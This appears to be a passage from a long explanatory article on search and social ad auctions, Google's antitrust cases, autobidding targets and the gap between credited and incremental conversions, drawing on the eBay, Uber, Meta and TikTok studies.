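Format pricing raises the charge for ads with extra features, such as additional links, which attract more clicks. If extra links bring the retailer 12 clicks per 100 showings instead of 10, and Google raises the price from $0.50 to $0.60 per click, the retailer pays $7.20 instead of $5.00. The two additional clicks therefore cost $1.10 each, which is more than the retailer's $1.00 bid, even though the average price per click is $0.60.

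Google also introduced a randomised auction, which sometimes swaps the top two ads when their scores are close. An advertiser that wants to be sure of the top position therefore has to bid well above its rival. In an auction where each advertiser's price depends on the bid below its own, prices rise when everyone bids more.

Jerry Dischler, a Google advertising executive, testified at the trial that changes to the auctions had raised prices by about 5% for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. The government's economist, Michael Whinston, estimated that one 2017 project, code-named Momiji, had raised them by 15%.

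Dischler also testified that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes. Mehta found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the normal "noise" of an auction. That mistake is easy to make. If the retailer's average price per click varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%, it would need about 32 weeks of data from before a 5% increase and 32 weeks from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. By then, its competitors and customers would have changed too. Google can measure the same effect much faster by applying the increase to a random share of auctions.

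An autobidder can make a price increase even harder to notice. In the earlier example of three batches of clicks, the retailer got 60 sales at an average cost of $19.33, against a target of $20. If every price rises by 5%, the autobidder stops buying some of the most expensive clicks and gets about 58 sales at $20. The retailer's report still shows a campaign on target, with slightly fewer sales.

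Google argued that its ads had become more useful, which justified higher prices, and that advertisers never pay more per click than their maximum bids. Mehta concluded that Google had charged more than a competitive market would allow and had set prices without considering what its rivals charged.

Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the final judgment repeats that Google broke the law through exclusive distribution agreements, which made it the default search engine on many devices and browsers. The auction changes were not themselves the violation, but the price increases helped prove that Google had monopoly power.

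### What Google did in its ad exchange

A second case concerned ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publisher ad servers, the software websites use to manage their ad space. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in the networks advertisers use to buy such ads.

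Texas and other states had brought a separate complaint in 2020, with allegations about how the software worked. They allege that Google used each buyer's past bids to set a reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept, for that buyer. This is called reserve price optimisation. Suppose the retailer regularly bids $0.40 in second-price auctions and its best rival bids $0.10. The retailer should pay $0.10, but a personal reserve of $0.35 makes it pay $0.35. It bid its true value because the second-price rule made that safe, and Google could then use those bids to charge it more. The states allege that Google at first kept the programme secret. If the retailer had known, it might have bid less to lower its future reserves.

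Under dynamic revenue share, Google varied its fee from one sale to the next. AdX normally kept 20% of the price. Suppose a publisher wants at least $1.00 for a thousand showings and the best bid on AdX is $1.20. After a 20% fee, the publisher would get $0.96, so there would be no sale. If AdX lowers its fee to about 17%, the publisher gets its $1.00 and AdX wins the sale. In a later version, Google could take more than 20% on other sales to bring its average back up, so a publisher that looked only at the average would see the usual fee.

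Brinkema's ruling treats dynamic revenue share as one way AdX won sales from rival exchanges. It worked together with "Last Look", which let AdX see the best competing price before making its own offer. The states also allege that Google deceived publishers and advertisers about the fee.

The states also describe Project Bernanke, which began in 2013. Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers could enter two of their bids in the same AdX auction. Suppose the two bids are $10 and $8 per thousand showings, and an outside buyer bids $5. The winner should pay $8, and the publisher should receive $8 less fees. According to the states, Google withheld the $8 bid, which lowered the publisher's price to $5, but still charged the winning advertiser $8 and put the other $3 into a pool. When another Google advertiser bid $6 against an outside bid of $7, Google could use $1 from the pool to win the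 auction for that advertiser.

In this example, the publisher loses $3, and the outside buyer loses an auction it should have won. Google's advertisers as a group may gain, although one of them has unknowingly paid part of another's bill. Google acknowledged the project in a court filing but denied wrongdoing.

| Practice | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Squashing, format pricing, randomised auctions | Found as facts in August 2024 and used as evidence of monopoly power |
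| Last Look | Found to be anticompetitive in April 2025 |
| Dynamic revenue share | Described in the April 2025 ruling as helping AdX against rivals; deception alleged by the states |
| Reserve price optimisation | Deception alleged by the states |
| Project Bernanke | Illegality alleged by the states; Google acknowledged the project but denied wrongdoing |

Google said after the April 2025 ruling that publishers have many options and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

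### Remedies and appeals

Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision addresses secret price increases by requiring Google to publicly disclose material changes to its search ad auctions. However, Mehta did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data on individual searches, or to restore an option to bid only on searches that match a keyword exactly. An advertiser may therefore learn that the auction has changed but lack the data to measure how much the change cost it.

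Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reject the whole verdict. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also told Mehta's court that the government is demanding measures beyond the existing order, Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported.

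In the Virginia case, Brinkema decided on 2 September 2026 that Google could keep AdX. She also declined to make Google release its ad server's auction logic as open-source software (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The rules she imposed instead will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted. Montoya (2026), who criticizes the decision in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that Google must let rival exchanges work with its ad server on the same terms as AdX. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance.

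One rule on bidding software bars Google from steering bids from AdWords, its most popular buying tool, to its own exchange and ad server unless advertisers instruct it to in order to meet their return goals. Advertisers who use autobidding have already given Google a return goal. If a target ROAS counted as an instruction, Google could defend almost any routing decision as an attempt to meet it. Montoya notes that Brinkema also exempted DV360, Google's buying platform for large advertisers, from the orders on sharing data and working with rivals.

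The European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over the same ad technology conduct, instead considered that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the US Justice Department praised Brinkema's remedies but left open an appeal over the rejected breakup. Google is appealing. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reported that publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail have urged a judge in New York not to postpone their own trial against Google while that appeal proceeds.

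### Meeting the target while losing money

A simpler conflict arises when the autobidder does exactly what the advertiser asked, and no court order about auctions would fix it. Suppose the retailer keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit before advertising, and sets a target ROAS of 4. The first $1,000 of ads brings in $8,000 of sales. That uses up the best ads, so the next $1,000 brings in only $2,000.

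| Total ad spending | Total sales | Average return | Return on the last $1,000 | Profit after ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8,000 | 8 | 8 | $1,400 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 5 | 2 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | $12,000 | 4 | 2 | $600 |

After $2,000 of spending, the average return is 5, still well above the target, but profit has fallen from $1,400 to $1,000. If more ads are available at the same return of 2, a value-maximising autobidder would spend another $1,000, bringing the average down to 4. The platform's revenue would then have tripled, and the retailer would have lost more than half of its profit.

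If *R*(*S*) is the sales value that *S* dollars of ads produce, the retailer's profit is

$$\Pi(S) = 0.3\,R(S) - S .$$

Profit is highest when one more dollar of ads brings in about $3.33 (1/0.3) in sales. A target ROAS restricts the average return, *R*(*S*)/*S*, but the retailer needs to restrict the return on the next dollar.

The usual research measure of efficiency can fail to show this loss. Aggarwal and colleagues define an advertiser's contribution to liquid welfare as its value divided by its target, up to its budget. For this retailer, the contribution rises from $2,000 in the first row to $3,000 in the last, while profit falls by $800. When an advertiser's target or budget binds, its contribution equals what it pays the platform. A platform that chose its auction design by this measure could therefore believe it was serving advertisers when it was mainly increasing its own revenue.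 The measure makes sense for an advertiser that really wants as many sales as possible at an average return of 4, for example to gain market share.

Researchers have also studied a stricter target that applies to each auction separately. With a minimum return of 4 on every purchase, the autobidder would reject the second $1,000. The standard search ad auction is also truthful for autobidders under this stricter target, though it generally isn't when the target applies to the total.

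### Whether to tell the autobidder the truth

With an ordinary average target, the retailer earns more by exaggerating the return it needs. It would accept a return of 3.33 on any purchase, but if it enters a target ROAS of 8, the autobidder stops after the first $1,000 and the retailer keeps its $1,400 profit. This works only if the retailer knows how its returns fall as spending rises. If competition lowers the return on the first batch to 7, a target of 8 could shut down a campaign that is still very profitable.

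That incentive comes from a mismatch between profit and sales value, but an advertiser that wants exactly what the autobidder maximises can also gain from a false report. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth showed this in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023). (This Mehta is a researcher at Google, not the judge.) They assumed that advertisers want as much value as possible within a budget or a target CPA, and found that an advertiser can do better by giving its autobidder a false limit under both first-price and second-price rules.

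A false limit can help an advertiser because rivals' autobidders react to it. Suppose the boot shop and the sandal shop from the earlier example are bidding on 100 boot clicks and 100 sandal clicks in second-price auctions. Each shop values a click at $1.00 in its own category and $0.50 in the other. This time neither has a budget limit, and each will spend up to $1 on ads for every $1 of value. If both autobidders use a multiplier of 2, each shop bids $2.00 in its own category and $1.00 in the other. Each wins the 100 clicks in its own category at $1.00 per click, paying $100 for $100 of value.

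Now the boot shop tells its autobidder that it would pay $1.20 for every $1 of value. The autobidder raises its multiplier to 2.1 and bids $1.05 for sandal clicks. The sandal shop would have to pay $1.05 for clicks worth $1.00, which would break its limit, so its autobidder cuts its bids to $1.00 for sandal clicks and $0.50 for boot clicks. The boot shop wins all the clicks, paying $50 for the boot clicks and $100 for the sandal clicks, and gets $150 of value for $150. By lying about its limit, it has gained 50% more value while staying within its true limit.

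The boot shop can't be sure of this result, because the market could settle at a different outcome and the sandal shop may lie too. If both overstate their limits, both may pay more than they can afford. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that advertisers have less to gain from lying when competition is intense for every search. They also found an exception to their main result. Honest reports are best in a first-price auction if the autobidders must use a single multiplier for all their bids, even though this isn't the best way to bid in such an auction.

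Li and Tang found that when advertisers set return targets, second-price auctions lose much of their theoretical advantage, and bids and returns can become unstable. So advertisers can't rely on the second-price rule, which makes honest bidding safe in a single auction, to make it safe to report their goals honestly to software that bids in thousands of auctions.

Work on first-price pacing is more encouraging. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, a 2019 study by Conitzer and others found in real-world data that advertisers had very little incentive to misreport their values or budgets. If an advertiser too small to move the market's prices misreported, it would mostly cause its own autobidder to buy the wrong ads. The result covers advertisers that have budgets and want to maximise value minus payment, so it does not contradict the findings about targets.

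Caragiannis and colleagues also calculate how much revenue a platform gives up by charging everyone the same price for the same ads. In their example, one buyer values a whole item at $10 but has only $6, and another values it at $4 and has $4. If the seller can set a separate price for each buyer, it can sell 60% of the item to the first for $6 and 40% to the second for $1.60, for a total of $7.60. It can make at most $6 with a single price.

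First-price pacing provably earns at least half of what a seller could make with separate prices for each buyer, and no system with a single price per item can guarantee more. If campaigns start at different times and the platform can't foresee them, the guarantee falls to a quarter. This is reassuring for a platform that wants to treat its advertisers alike, but it also means that in some markets a platform could double its revenue by setting personal prices, provided that buyers reported their values honestly. The states accuse Google of similar pricing in their claim about personal reserves.

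### Writing the platform's revenue into the problem

*PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for autobidders on platforms that own the ad space, run the auction and bid for advertisers. The researchers, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and two universities, explicitly include the platform's interests in the bidding problem. They argue that algorithms on such platforms have to balance advertisers' objectives with the platform's revenue.

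Their formulation adds a third kind of limit to the usual ones on budget and cost:

$$\sum_i e_{il} \le O_l \quad \text{for every platform objective } l .$$

Here *e*ᵢₗ is the effect of ad opportunity *i* on the platform's measure *l*, and *O*ₗ is the threshold for that measure. For example, they suggest requiring that the platform's total revenue not fall below what an existing bidding method would have earned. This floor fits the formula if revenue is entered as a negative number, which turns the floor into a ceiling.

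Suppose a platform's advertisers now spend $100,000 for 5,000 sales, and a new algorithm would get them the same sales for $90,000. Every advertiser would be at least as well off, and the algorithm would meet every budget and target, but it would fail the revenue test by $10,000. To pass, it would have to spend that $10,000 on more ads, even if they were hardly worth buying. Advertisers who checked their budgets and targets would find nothing wrong.

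The benchmark replays logged ad traffic to 48 competing advertisers. In one test, all of them use the same algorithm, which can reveal inflated bids or collusion. In another, half use a new algorithm and half keep an old one, and the new one should not make the others worse off. Platform-level tests like these can protect advertisers too. Yang and colleagues also include a minimum price to stop the simulated advertisers from settling on low bids that would reduce the platform's revenue. This is a sensible precaution for a seller, given how Q-learning bidders behave, but the platform would be using its control of the auction to limit how well its own bidders can do for their clients.

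*PlatformBid* shows that researchers at a large platform consider revenue a proper part of the bidding problem. It does not establish that Google or Meta uses a revenue constraint, but the possibility matters to advertisers because a platform could add one without changing any setting in their accounts.

### Why advertisers still delegate

An advertiser may reasonably accept all this if the platform's bidder is much better than its own. Suppose half of the clicks for sale have a 3% chance of leading to a sale, half have a 1% chance, and all cost $0.30. A retailer that can't tell them apart buys 500 clicks with a budget of $150 and gets ten sales on average. If the platform can tell them apart, its autobidder buys 500 of the better clicks and gets 15. But if the platform raised the price of those clicks to $0.45, the retailer would get ten sales for its $150, the same as bidding on its own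 at the old price. Better prediction can therefore benefit both sides, or the platform can take nearly all of the gain.

Whether the platform gains by choosing worse clicks depends partly on the retailer's limits. If the $150 budget binds, the platform collects $150 whichever clicks it buys, so it gains nothing immediately from the worse ones. Suppose instead that the retailer sets no budget and a target CPA of $20, and that 500 clicks of each kind are for sale. The autobidder will buy all of them, so the retailer gets no benefit from the platform's better predictions. It spends $300 on 20 sales, and the average of $15 per sale is within the target even though the last five sales cost $30 each.

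Platforms also need to keep their customers. Suppose 1% of a platform's advertisers normally leave each month, and the platform can double their monthly spending by buying them ads of little value. Doing so pays off over time unless at least 2% then leave each month. In a competitive market, disappointed advertisers might well leave that fast. Mehta's finding that Google could raise search ad prices without considering its rivals suggests that this pressure is weak in search.

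The evidence for the benefits comes largely from companies that sell the service. Aggarwal and colleagues, who all worked at Google, write that autobidding gives advertisers a much simpler interface and better performance because it can use predictions in real time. Google has told advertisers, based on its internal data from 2021, that switching from a target CPA to a target ROAS can bring 14% more conversion value at a similar return. If sales and ad spending both rose by 14%, profit would too, which would be a real gain if the ads had caused the sales. But both are Google's own autobidding strategies, so the comparison doesn't show how either would compare with an independent bidder.

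In a more modest test, an online experiment on Kuaishou's ad platform, Yang and colleagues found that their new bidding method improved a measure they call target cost by 0.68%. Four of the paper's eight authors listed Kuaishou as their affiliation, and a fifth did the work as an intern there. That gain would be worth a lot across a large platform, but a single advertiser could lose much more than that from a badly chosen target.

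## Bidders that meet their targets without adding sales

A platform credits a sale to an ad if the buyer clicked or watched the ad shortly before buying, even if the ad did not influence the purchase. The advertiser wants incremental conversions, which are sales that would not have happened without the ad. An autobidder learns from credited sales, so it can meet its target every month while adding few sales or none.

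### Why the bidder seeks out people who were going to buy

Suppose a regular customer has already picked out a pair of boots and types the shoe retailer's name into Google. The customer has a 50% chance of buying, with or without an ad. A newcomer who has never heard of the shop searches for "leather boots", and has a 2% chance of buying after clicking the ad and no chance otherwise. With a target CPA of $20, the simple calculation gives a bid of $10 for the regular's click and $0.40 for the newcomer's. But the regular's click is worth nothing to the retailer. If *T* is the target, the two quantities are

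$$\text{bid} = T \cdot P(\text{sale} \mid \text{ad}), \qquad \text{worth} = T \cdot \big[P(\text{sale} \mid \text{ad}) - P(\text{sale} \mid \text{no ad})\big].$$

Suppose regulars' clicks cost $1 each and bring in credited sales at $2 apiece, while newcomers' clicks cost $0.30 each and bring in sales at $15 apiece. An autobidder with a tight budget buys the regulars' clicks first. A hundred of those clicks produce 50 credited sales for $100, which is $900 less than a target average of $20 per sale allows. If the target is the only limit, the autobidder can then buy other sales at far more than $20 each and still meet it.

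Signals that make a prediction more accurate, such as earlier visits to the retailer's site, can make this worse, because someone who has visited before may well come back without an ad.

*Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) proposes that autobidders bid according to an ad's causal effect instead. No one can observe whether a person who saw an ad would have bought without it, so the bidder has to withhold some ads at random and compare people who were shown the ad with people who weren't. This means giving up some ads that might have worked. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) adds that a sale often follows several ads whose effects are mixed together.

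### eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay used algorithms to manage more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, which it updated daily and fed automatically to the search engines. Its economists tested what the ads achieved by turning many of them off. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014; published in *Econometrica* in 2015) reports the results.

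The first test covered brand keywords, which are searches that include the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google, which served as the comparison. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6%, but most of the drop was seasonal. After adjusting for the season, eBay kept 99.5% of its clicks, because people clicked the free link to eBay in the ordinary search results instead.

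The missing 0.5% of all clicks came to about 1.5% of the clicks eBay had been paying for. If a brand click cost $0.10, each additional click would have cost about $6.67. The loss could have been as high as 4% of all clicks, or about 12% of the paid ones, but even then nearly nine in ten paid clicks would have been unnecessary. In a follow-up test in Germany in January 2013, eBay stopped its brand ads in eight of the 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

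Ads on other keywords, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul", should be more likely to add sales, since the searcher may not have eBay in mind. eBay stopped its Google ads on these keywords for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US media regions. Blake and colleagues drew candidate regions at random, then used an algorithm to divide them into two groups with similar sales histories. The division was therefore not purely random, but sales in the two groups had followed the same trend before the test.

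Sales credited to the ads fell by more than 72% in the regions without ads. Some credited sales remained because Google and eBay sometimes misjudged where a user was. Total sales hardly changed. The ads had been adding an estimated 0.66% to sales, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

The ads had a small effect on average, but they brought in new registered users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. People who had bought three or more times bought about as much without the ads. But these frequent buyers clicked on ads too, and they accounted for most of the spending. Those who bought more than 50 times a year made 4% of their purchases through paid search clicks. Blake and colleagues did not test whether eBay's algorithms had learned to favour frequent buyers, but an algorithm that learned from credited sales would have been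 rewarded for doing so.

Counting incremental clicks would not have revealed the problem. Google researchers had reported that about 89% of paid search clicks would not have happened without the ads. Most of eBay's lost clicks on non-brand ads did not come back through free search results either, but the sales came back anyway. A shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times before buying one guitar, so removing an ad can reduce clicks without reducing sales.

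### How bad was the return?

Blake and colleagues estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads, at least in the short run. If *β* is the proportional increase in sales from the ads, *R* is revenue with ads and *S* is ad spending, the return is

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{R}{S} - 1 = \frac{0.00659}{1.00659}\cdot\frac{2{,}880.64}{51} - 1 \approx -0.63 ,$$

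with revenue and spending in millions of dollars. The 95% confidence interval runs from −124% to −3%. A return below −100% would mean that the ads had reduced sales, which is unlikely but which the data can't exclude.

The effect on sales is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the return is clearly negative because the ads had to raise sales by about 1.8% to pay for themselves. Even the top of the estimated range is slightly below that.

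That makes the result sensitive to the figures for revenue and spending, which did not come from eBay's private accounts. The $51 million is one month's spending, as reported in the press, multiplied by twelve. If the true figure were $45 million, the best estimate would still be a loss of about 58%, but the interval would extend to a gain of about 10%. The calculation also leaves out anything that new customers spent later.

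A conventional analysis, without an experiment, would have greatly overestimated the return on the ads. When Blake and colleagues compared spending and sales from before the test, they got a return of more than 4,100%, or more than 1,400% after adjusting for dates and regions. These estimates were too high because spending on search ads rises when people search and click more, which they do when they are about to buy.

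### Companies that people don't already know

eBay had two advantages that a small shop lacks. Most Americans already knew what it sold, and someone who searched for its name would find a free link near the top of the page. Blake and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or small companies. A new seller of widgets probably won't appear anywhere near the top of the free results for "widget", so if it turns off its ads, searchers may never find it.

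Experiments at less famous companies found less waste. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (Ju, Zhao and Aral, 2025) summarises a similar test at the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, where free search results recovered less than half of the lost paid traffic. Two other studies put the overlap between paid and free search traffic at about 37% and 38%. If 37% of paid visitors would have come through free results anyway, a business paying $1 per click spends about $1.59 per additional visitor, which many businesses could afford.

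A rival might also buy ads on a company's name and take customers who were looking for that company. Blake and colleagues did not see competitors start doing this after eBay stopped buying ads on its own name, but it might happen to a smaller brand.

### Uber's missing installs

Uber's experience in 2017 is better known, but the evidence is weaker. Kevin Frisch, who then ran Uber's performance marketing, later said on a podcast that the company had turned off $100 million of its $150 million in annual spending on ads for its app and "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs", as quoted in indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*. Installs that Uber had credited to ads now showed up as organic, meaning they came without an ad. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* gives the same account, also from the podcast.

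Frisch described a before-and-after comparison, with no regional control group like eBay's. If demand for Uber was growing anyway, total installs could have stayed flat even if the ads would have added some. The switch from paid to organic installs is stronger evidence, because it suggests that many of the users credited to the ads would have come without them.

Uber blamed fraud and sued. One alleged method, click flooding, exploits the rules for crediting installs to ads. An ad network reports huge numbers of clicks that never happened, then claims credit when some of the phones' owners install the app on their own. If it reports clicks from a million phones and 0.5% of their owners install Uber within the conversion window, it can claim 5,000 installs. The installs are real, so a check for fake users would find nothing wrong.

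Uber said it had paid the agency Fetch more than $82.5 million and suffered at least $50 million in damages, The Express Tribune reported. Uber also sued five ad technology companies that had received $70 million through Fetch, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing*.

The lawsuits established much less than Uber alleged. The ad network Phunware had sued Uber over $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber countersued for up to $17 million. According to Reed Smith (2021), Uber's own law firm, the court dismissed Phunware's case and entered a default judgment against it because it had destroyed evidence, including logs of where it had placed the ads. The judgment was a serious penalty, not a finding after a trial. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2020) shows that the companies settled for $6 million and that both denied wrongdoing. Another defendant, Taptica,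 settled through its parent company for $1.7 million, also without a court finding of wrongdoing, according to Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020). These settlements don't show how much of the $100 million went to fraudsters and how much bought genuine ads for people who were going to install Uber anyway.

Ads for other apps have had the opposite effect. Ju and colleagues studied a mobile game developer that stopped nearly all its advertising for about three weeks in 2018 or 2019. Organic installs fell by 20–30%, whereas they should have risen, as they did at Uber, if the ads had been taking credit for them. Paid installs had probably been pushing the games up the app stores' popularity charts, where other people found them. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and the developer had increased its spending just before the shutdown, so the size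 of the drop is uncertain. But in longer-term data, each $100 of advertising was associated with about 32 paid installs and 2.2 additional organic ones.

### When the bidder learns from false conversions

Some credited conversions involve no customer. Many businesses count a completed contact form, or lead, as a conversion. A bot can fill in the form, and the autobidder will count the lead as a success and bid for more clicks like the one that produced it.

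Suppose a kitchen fitter spends $400 a week on 1,000 clicks. Real people fill in the form after 2% of clicks, but on one group of websites the visitors are bots, which fill it in after 10% of clicks. The autobidder records a higher conversion rate on these sites and moves money towards them.

| | Clicks from bot sites | Real leads | False leads | Reported cost per lead | Cost per real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
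| First week | 100 | 18 | 10 | $14.29 | $22.22 |
| Later week | 500 | 10 | 50 | $6.67 | $40.00 |

The report shows the cost per lead falling by more than half while the fitter's real cost nearly doubles. An alarm for spending without conversions would not go off here, though it would have caught Meta's failures in 2023. A site that earns money from ad clicks also has a reason to send bots that fill in forms, because the autobidder will then pay more for its traffic.

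Google's Performance Max campaigns automate bidding, targeting and ad design across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. Google tells advertisers who use them that accurate conversion data "control the output of AI-powered campaigns". Its *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* recommends reCAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots), checks on the advertiser's own server, and optimising for leads that the business has confirmed as promising.

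Evidence of how often bots mislead autobidders is mostly anecdotal. *When "More Leads" Isn't a Win*, by the marketing agency Kontrolit, describes campaigns in which reported conversions rose while sales teams found that most of the leads didn't exist. The agency began checking every lead before sending the data back to Google. In Web Eminence's *How to Fix Spam Conversions and Fake Leads in Google Ads*, a consultant recounts that when one client paused Performance Max, the fake leads stopped, but so did some good ones. The client turned Performance Max back on, and after three or four weeks the fake leads stopped without explanation.

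Checking leads first gives the autobidder less to learn from. For campaigns that bid on the value of leads, Google suggests choosing a goal that is close to a sale but still gets at least 15 conversions in 30 days. If the fitter gets 60 real leads a month and one in ten becomes a customer, sales alone would give the autobidder only six examples. The fitter might use an intermediate step as the goal, such as a booked home visit, which a bot can't easily fake. A booking still wouldn't show whether the customer would have called without seeing an ad.

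### Why an A/B test can pick the wrong ad

An advertiser can run an A/B test on the platform to find out which of two ads works better. The platform randomly divides users into two groups and makes each ad available to only one of them. The delivery algorithm then chooses who sees the ad within each group, so the two ads may reach different kinds of people despite the random split. Researchers call this divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2025) warned that an experimenter "should not expect users to be randomly assigned to ad treatments".

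Suppose the shoe retailer tests a loyalty ad against an ad that introduces the shop. Regulars have a 10% chance of buying, whichever ad they see. Newcomers have a 1% chance, which the introductory ad raises to 2%. The algorithm shows the loyalty ad to 800 regulars and 200 newcomers, and the introductory ad to 200 regulars and 800 newcomers. If the platform credits every purchase to the ad the buyer saw, the loyalty ad wins by 82 sales to 36. But the loyalty ad caused no sales, while the introductory ad caused eight.

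*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the ads in an A/B test reach different kinds of people, using 181,890 of Meta's tests. It compared the people who saw each ad on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of comparisons, the groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

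Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time, and they argue that divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser that will let the algorithm choose the audience may want to know how each ad performs with the audience it would get. This argument is reasonable if the retailer wants to know which ad will collect more credited sales. But an A/B test doesn't show which ad adds more sales, because it has no group that sees neither ad.

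Advertisers can reduce the differences by giving both ads identical settings and fixing where they appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all their conditions. They found 17 more such tests in two years of data.

### What a holdout test measures

A holdout test withholds the ads from a random group of people to measure what the ads caused. In Meta's version, called a Lift test, the normal ad selection process runs for everyone. If the retailer's ad wins the auction for someone in the holdout group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad. The algorithm's choices therefore affect both groups in the same way. Meta counts all conversions in both groups, including those by people who never clicked or saw the ad. In 3,204 of these tests, Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance between the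 groups beyond chance.

For example, suppose the retailer makes its ads available to 900,000 people and withholds them from 100,000. In the first group, 9,900 people (1.1%) buy, and in the holdout group, 1,000 (1.0%) do. The ads caused about 0.1% × 900,000 = 900 sales. If the campaign cost $30,000 and the platform credited it with 3,000 sales, the report shows a cost of $10 per sale, but each sale the ads caused cost about $33.

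Even with a million people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 310 to 1,490 additional sales, or from $96 down to $20 per additional sale. A retailer with a $20 target could conclude that the campaign probably lost money, but could not tell which of its ads or keywords caused the loss. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes experiments as the true measure of incrementality but too noisy and coarse to assign credit to individual ads. The advertiser also loses any sales that the withheld ads would have brought.

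A holdout test can miss benefits that also reach people who aren't shown the ads. In the game developer's case, people in a holdout group would still have seen the games higher in the charts, so a test would have understated the ads' effect. Ju and colleagues warn that tests of app ads may do this systematically.

### How far credit exceeds effect

Large sets of experiments show that the gap varies widely. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) analysed 2,226 results from 998 experiments on Meta, each with at least a million people in the group eligible for ads. It compared the experimental results with last-click credit, which counts a conversion if the person clicked the most recent ad within the previous seven days. On average, credited conversions per dollar spent were 1.33 times incremental conversions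 per dollar spent.

*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in TikTok's advertising to attract new users to its own app. The researchers ran 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets and published detailed figures for eight results, each for one market and channel. In those eight, the number of new users credited to the ads was 2.8 to 4.3 times the number the experiments showed the ads had brought in.

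| Advertising | Credited conversions per incremental one | Real cost when the report shows $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, e-commerce | 1.2 | $24 |
| Meta, retail | 1.5 | $30 |
| Meta, travel | 2.0 | $40 |
| TikTok's ads for its own app | 2.8 to 4.3 | $56 to $87 |

The ads on Meta worked, and in e-commerce the ordinary reports were fairly accurate. Gordon and colleagues think last-click credit is more informative on social media than on search engines, because people scrolling through Facebook usually haven't set out to buy something. Their data come from large US campaigns between November 2019 and March 2020, so the ratios may have changed. Most people already know TikTok, as they do eBay, which may help explain TikTok's larger gap.

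An advertiser that learns its ratio can't fix the problem by cutting the budget. In the example of regulars and newcomers, the autobidder would first drop the sales to newcomers, which cost $15 each, and keep the sales to regulars, which cost $2. The retailer would do better to change what the autobidder may buy. For example, Google lets Performance Max advertisers exclude searches for their own brand.

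Platforms are also starting to correct how they credit ads for sales. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on the Meta experiments to predict a campaign's incremental conversions from data that every campaign produces, including its last-click count. For campaigns outside its training data, the model explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the raw last-click figure. Amazon uses a version to calibrate how it assigns credit, and Meta has independently developed a similar product called Incremental Attribution. TikTok uses its experiments to correct its daily counts, and in the eight results reported in detail, the corrected figures came within 10% of the experimental ones. After teams at TikTok began using these figures to move money, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues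 had no comparison group for that change, so other causes may have contributed.

An autobidder that learned from corrected figures would be less likely to target regular customers, but errors in the correction would affect its bids. If the model overrated some kind of click, the autobidder would buy more of it, just as it does with false leads. The model of the Meta experiments also became less accurate when applied to campaigns unlike those it was trained on. The share of variation it explained fell by about 21 percentage points when it predicted results from a different campaign year, and by 25 points when it predicted results for travel companies after training only on other industries. A platform that relies on such a model therefore has to keep running holdout tests, including on the kinds of campaign towards which its autobidder has shifted spending.

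## Outside audits of automated advertising

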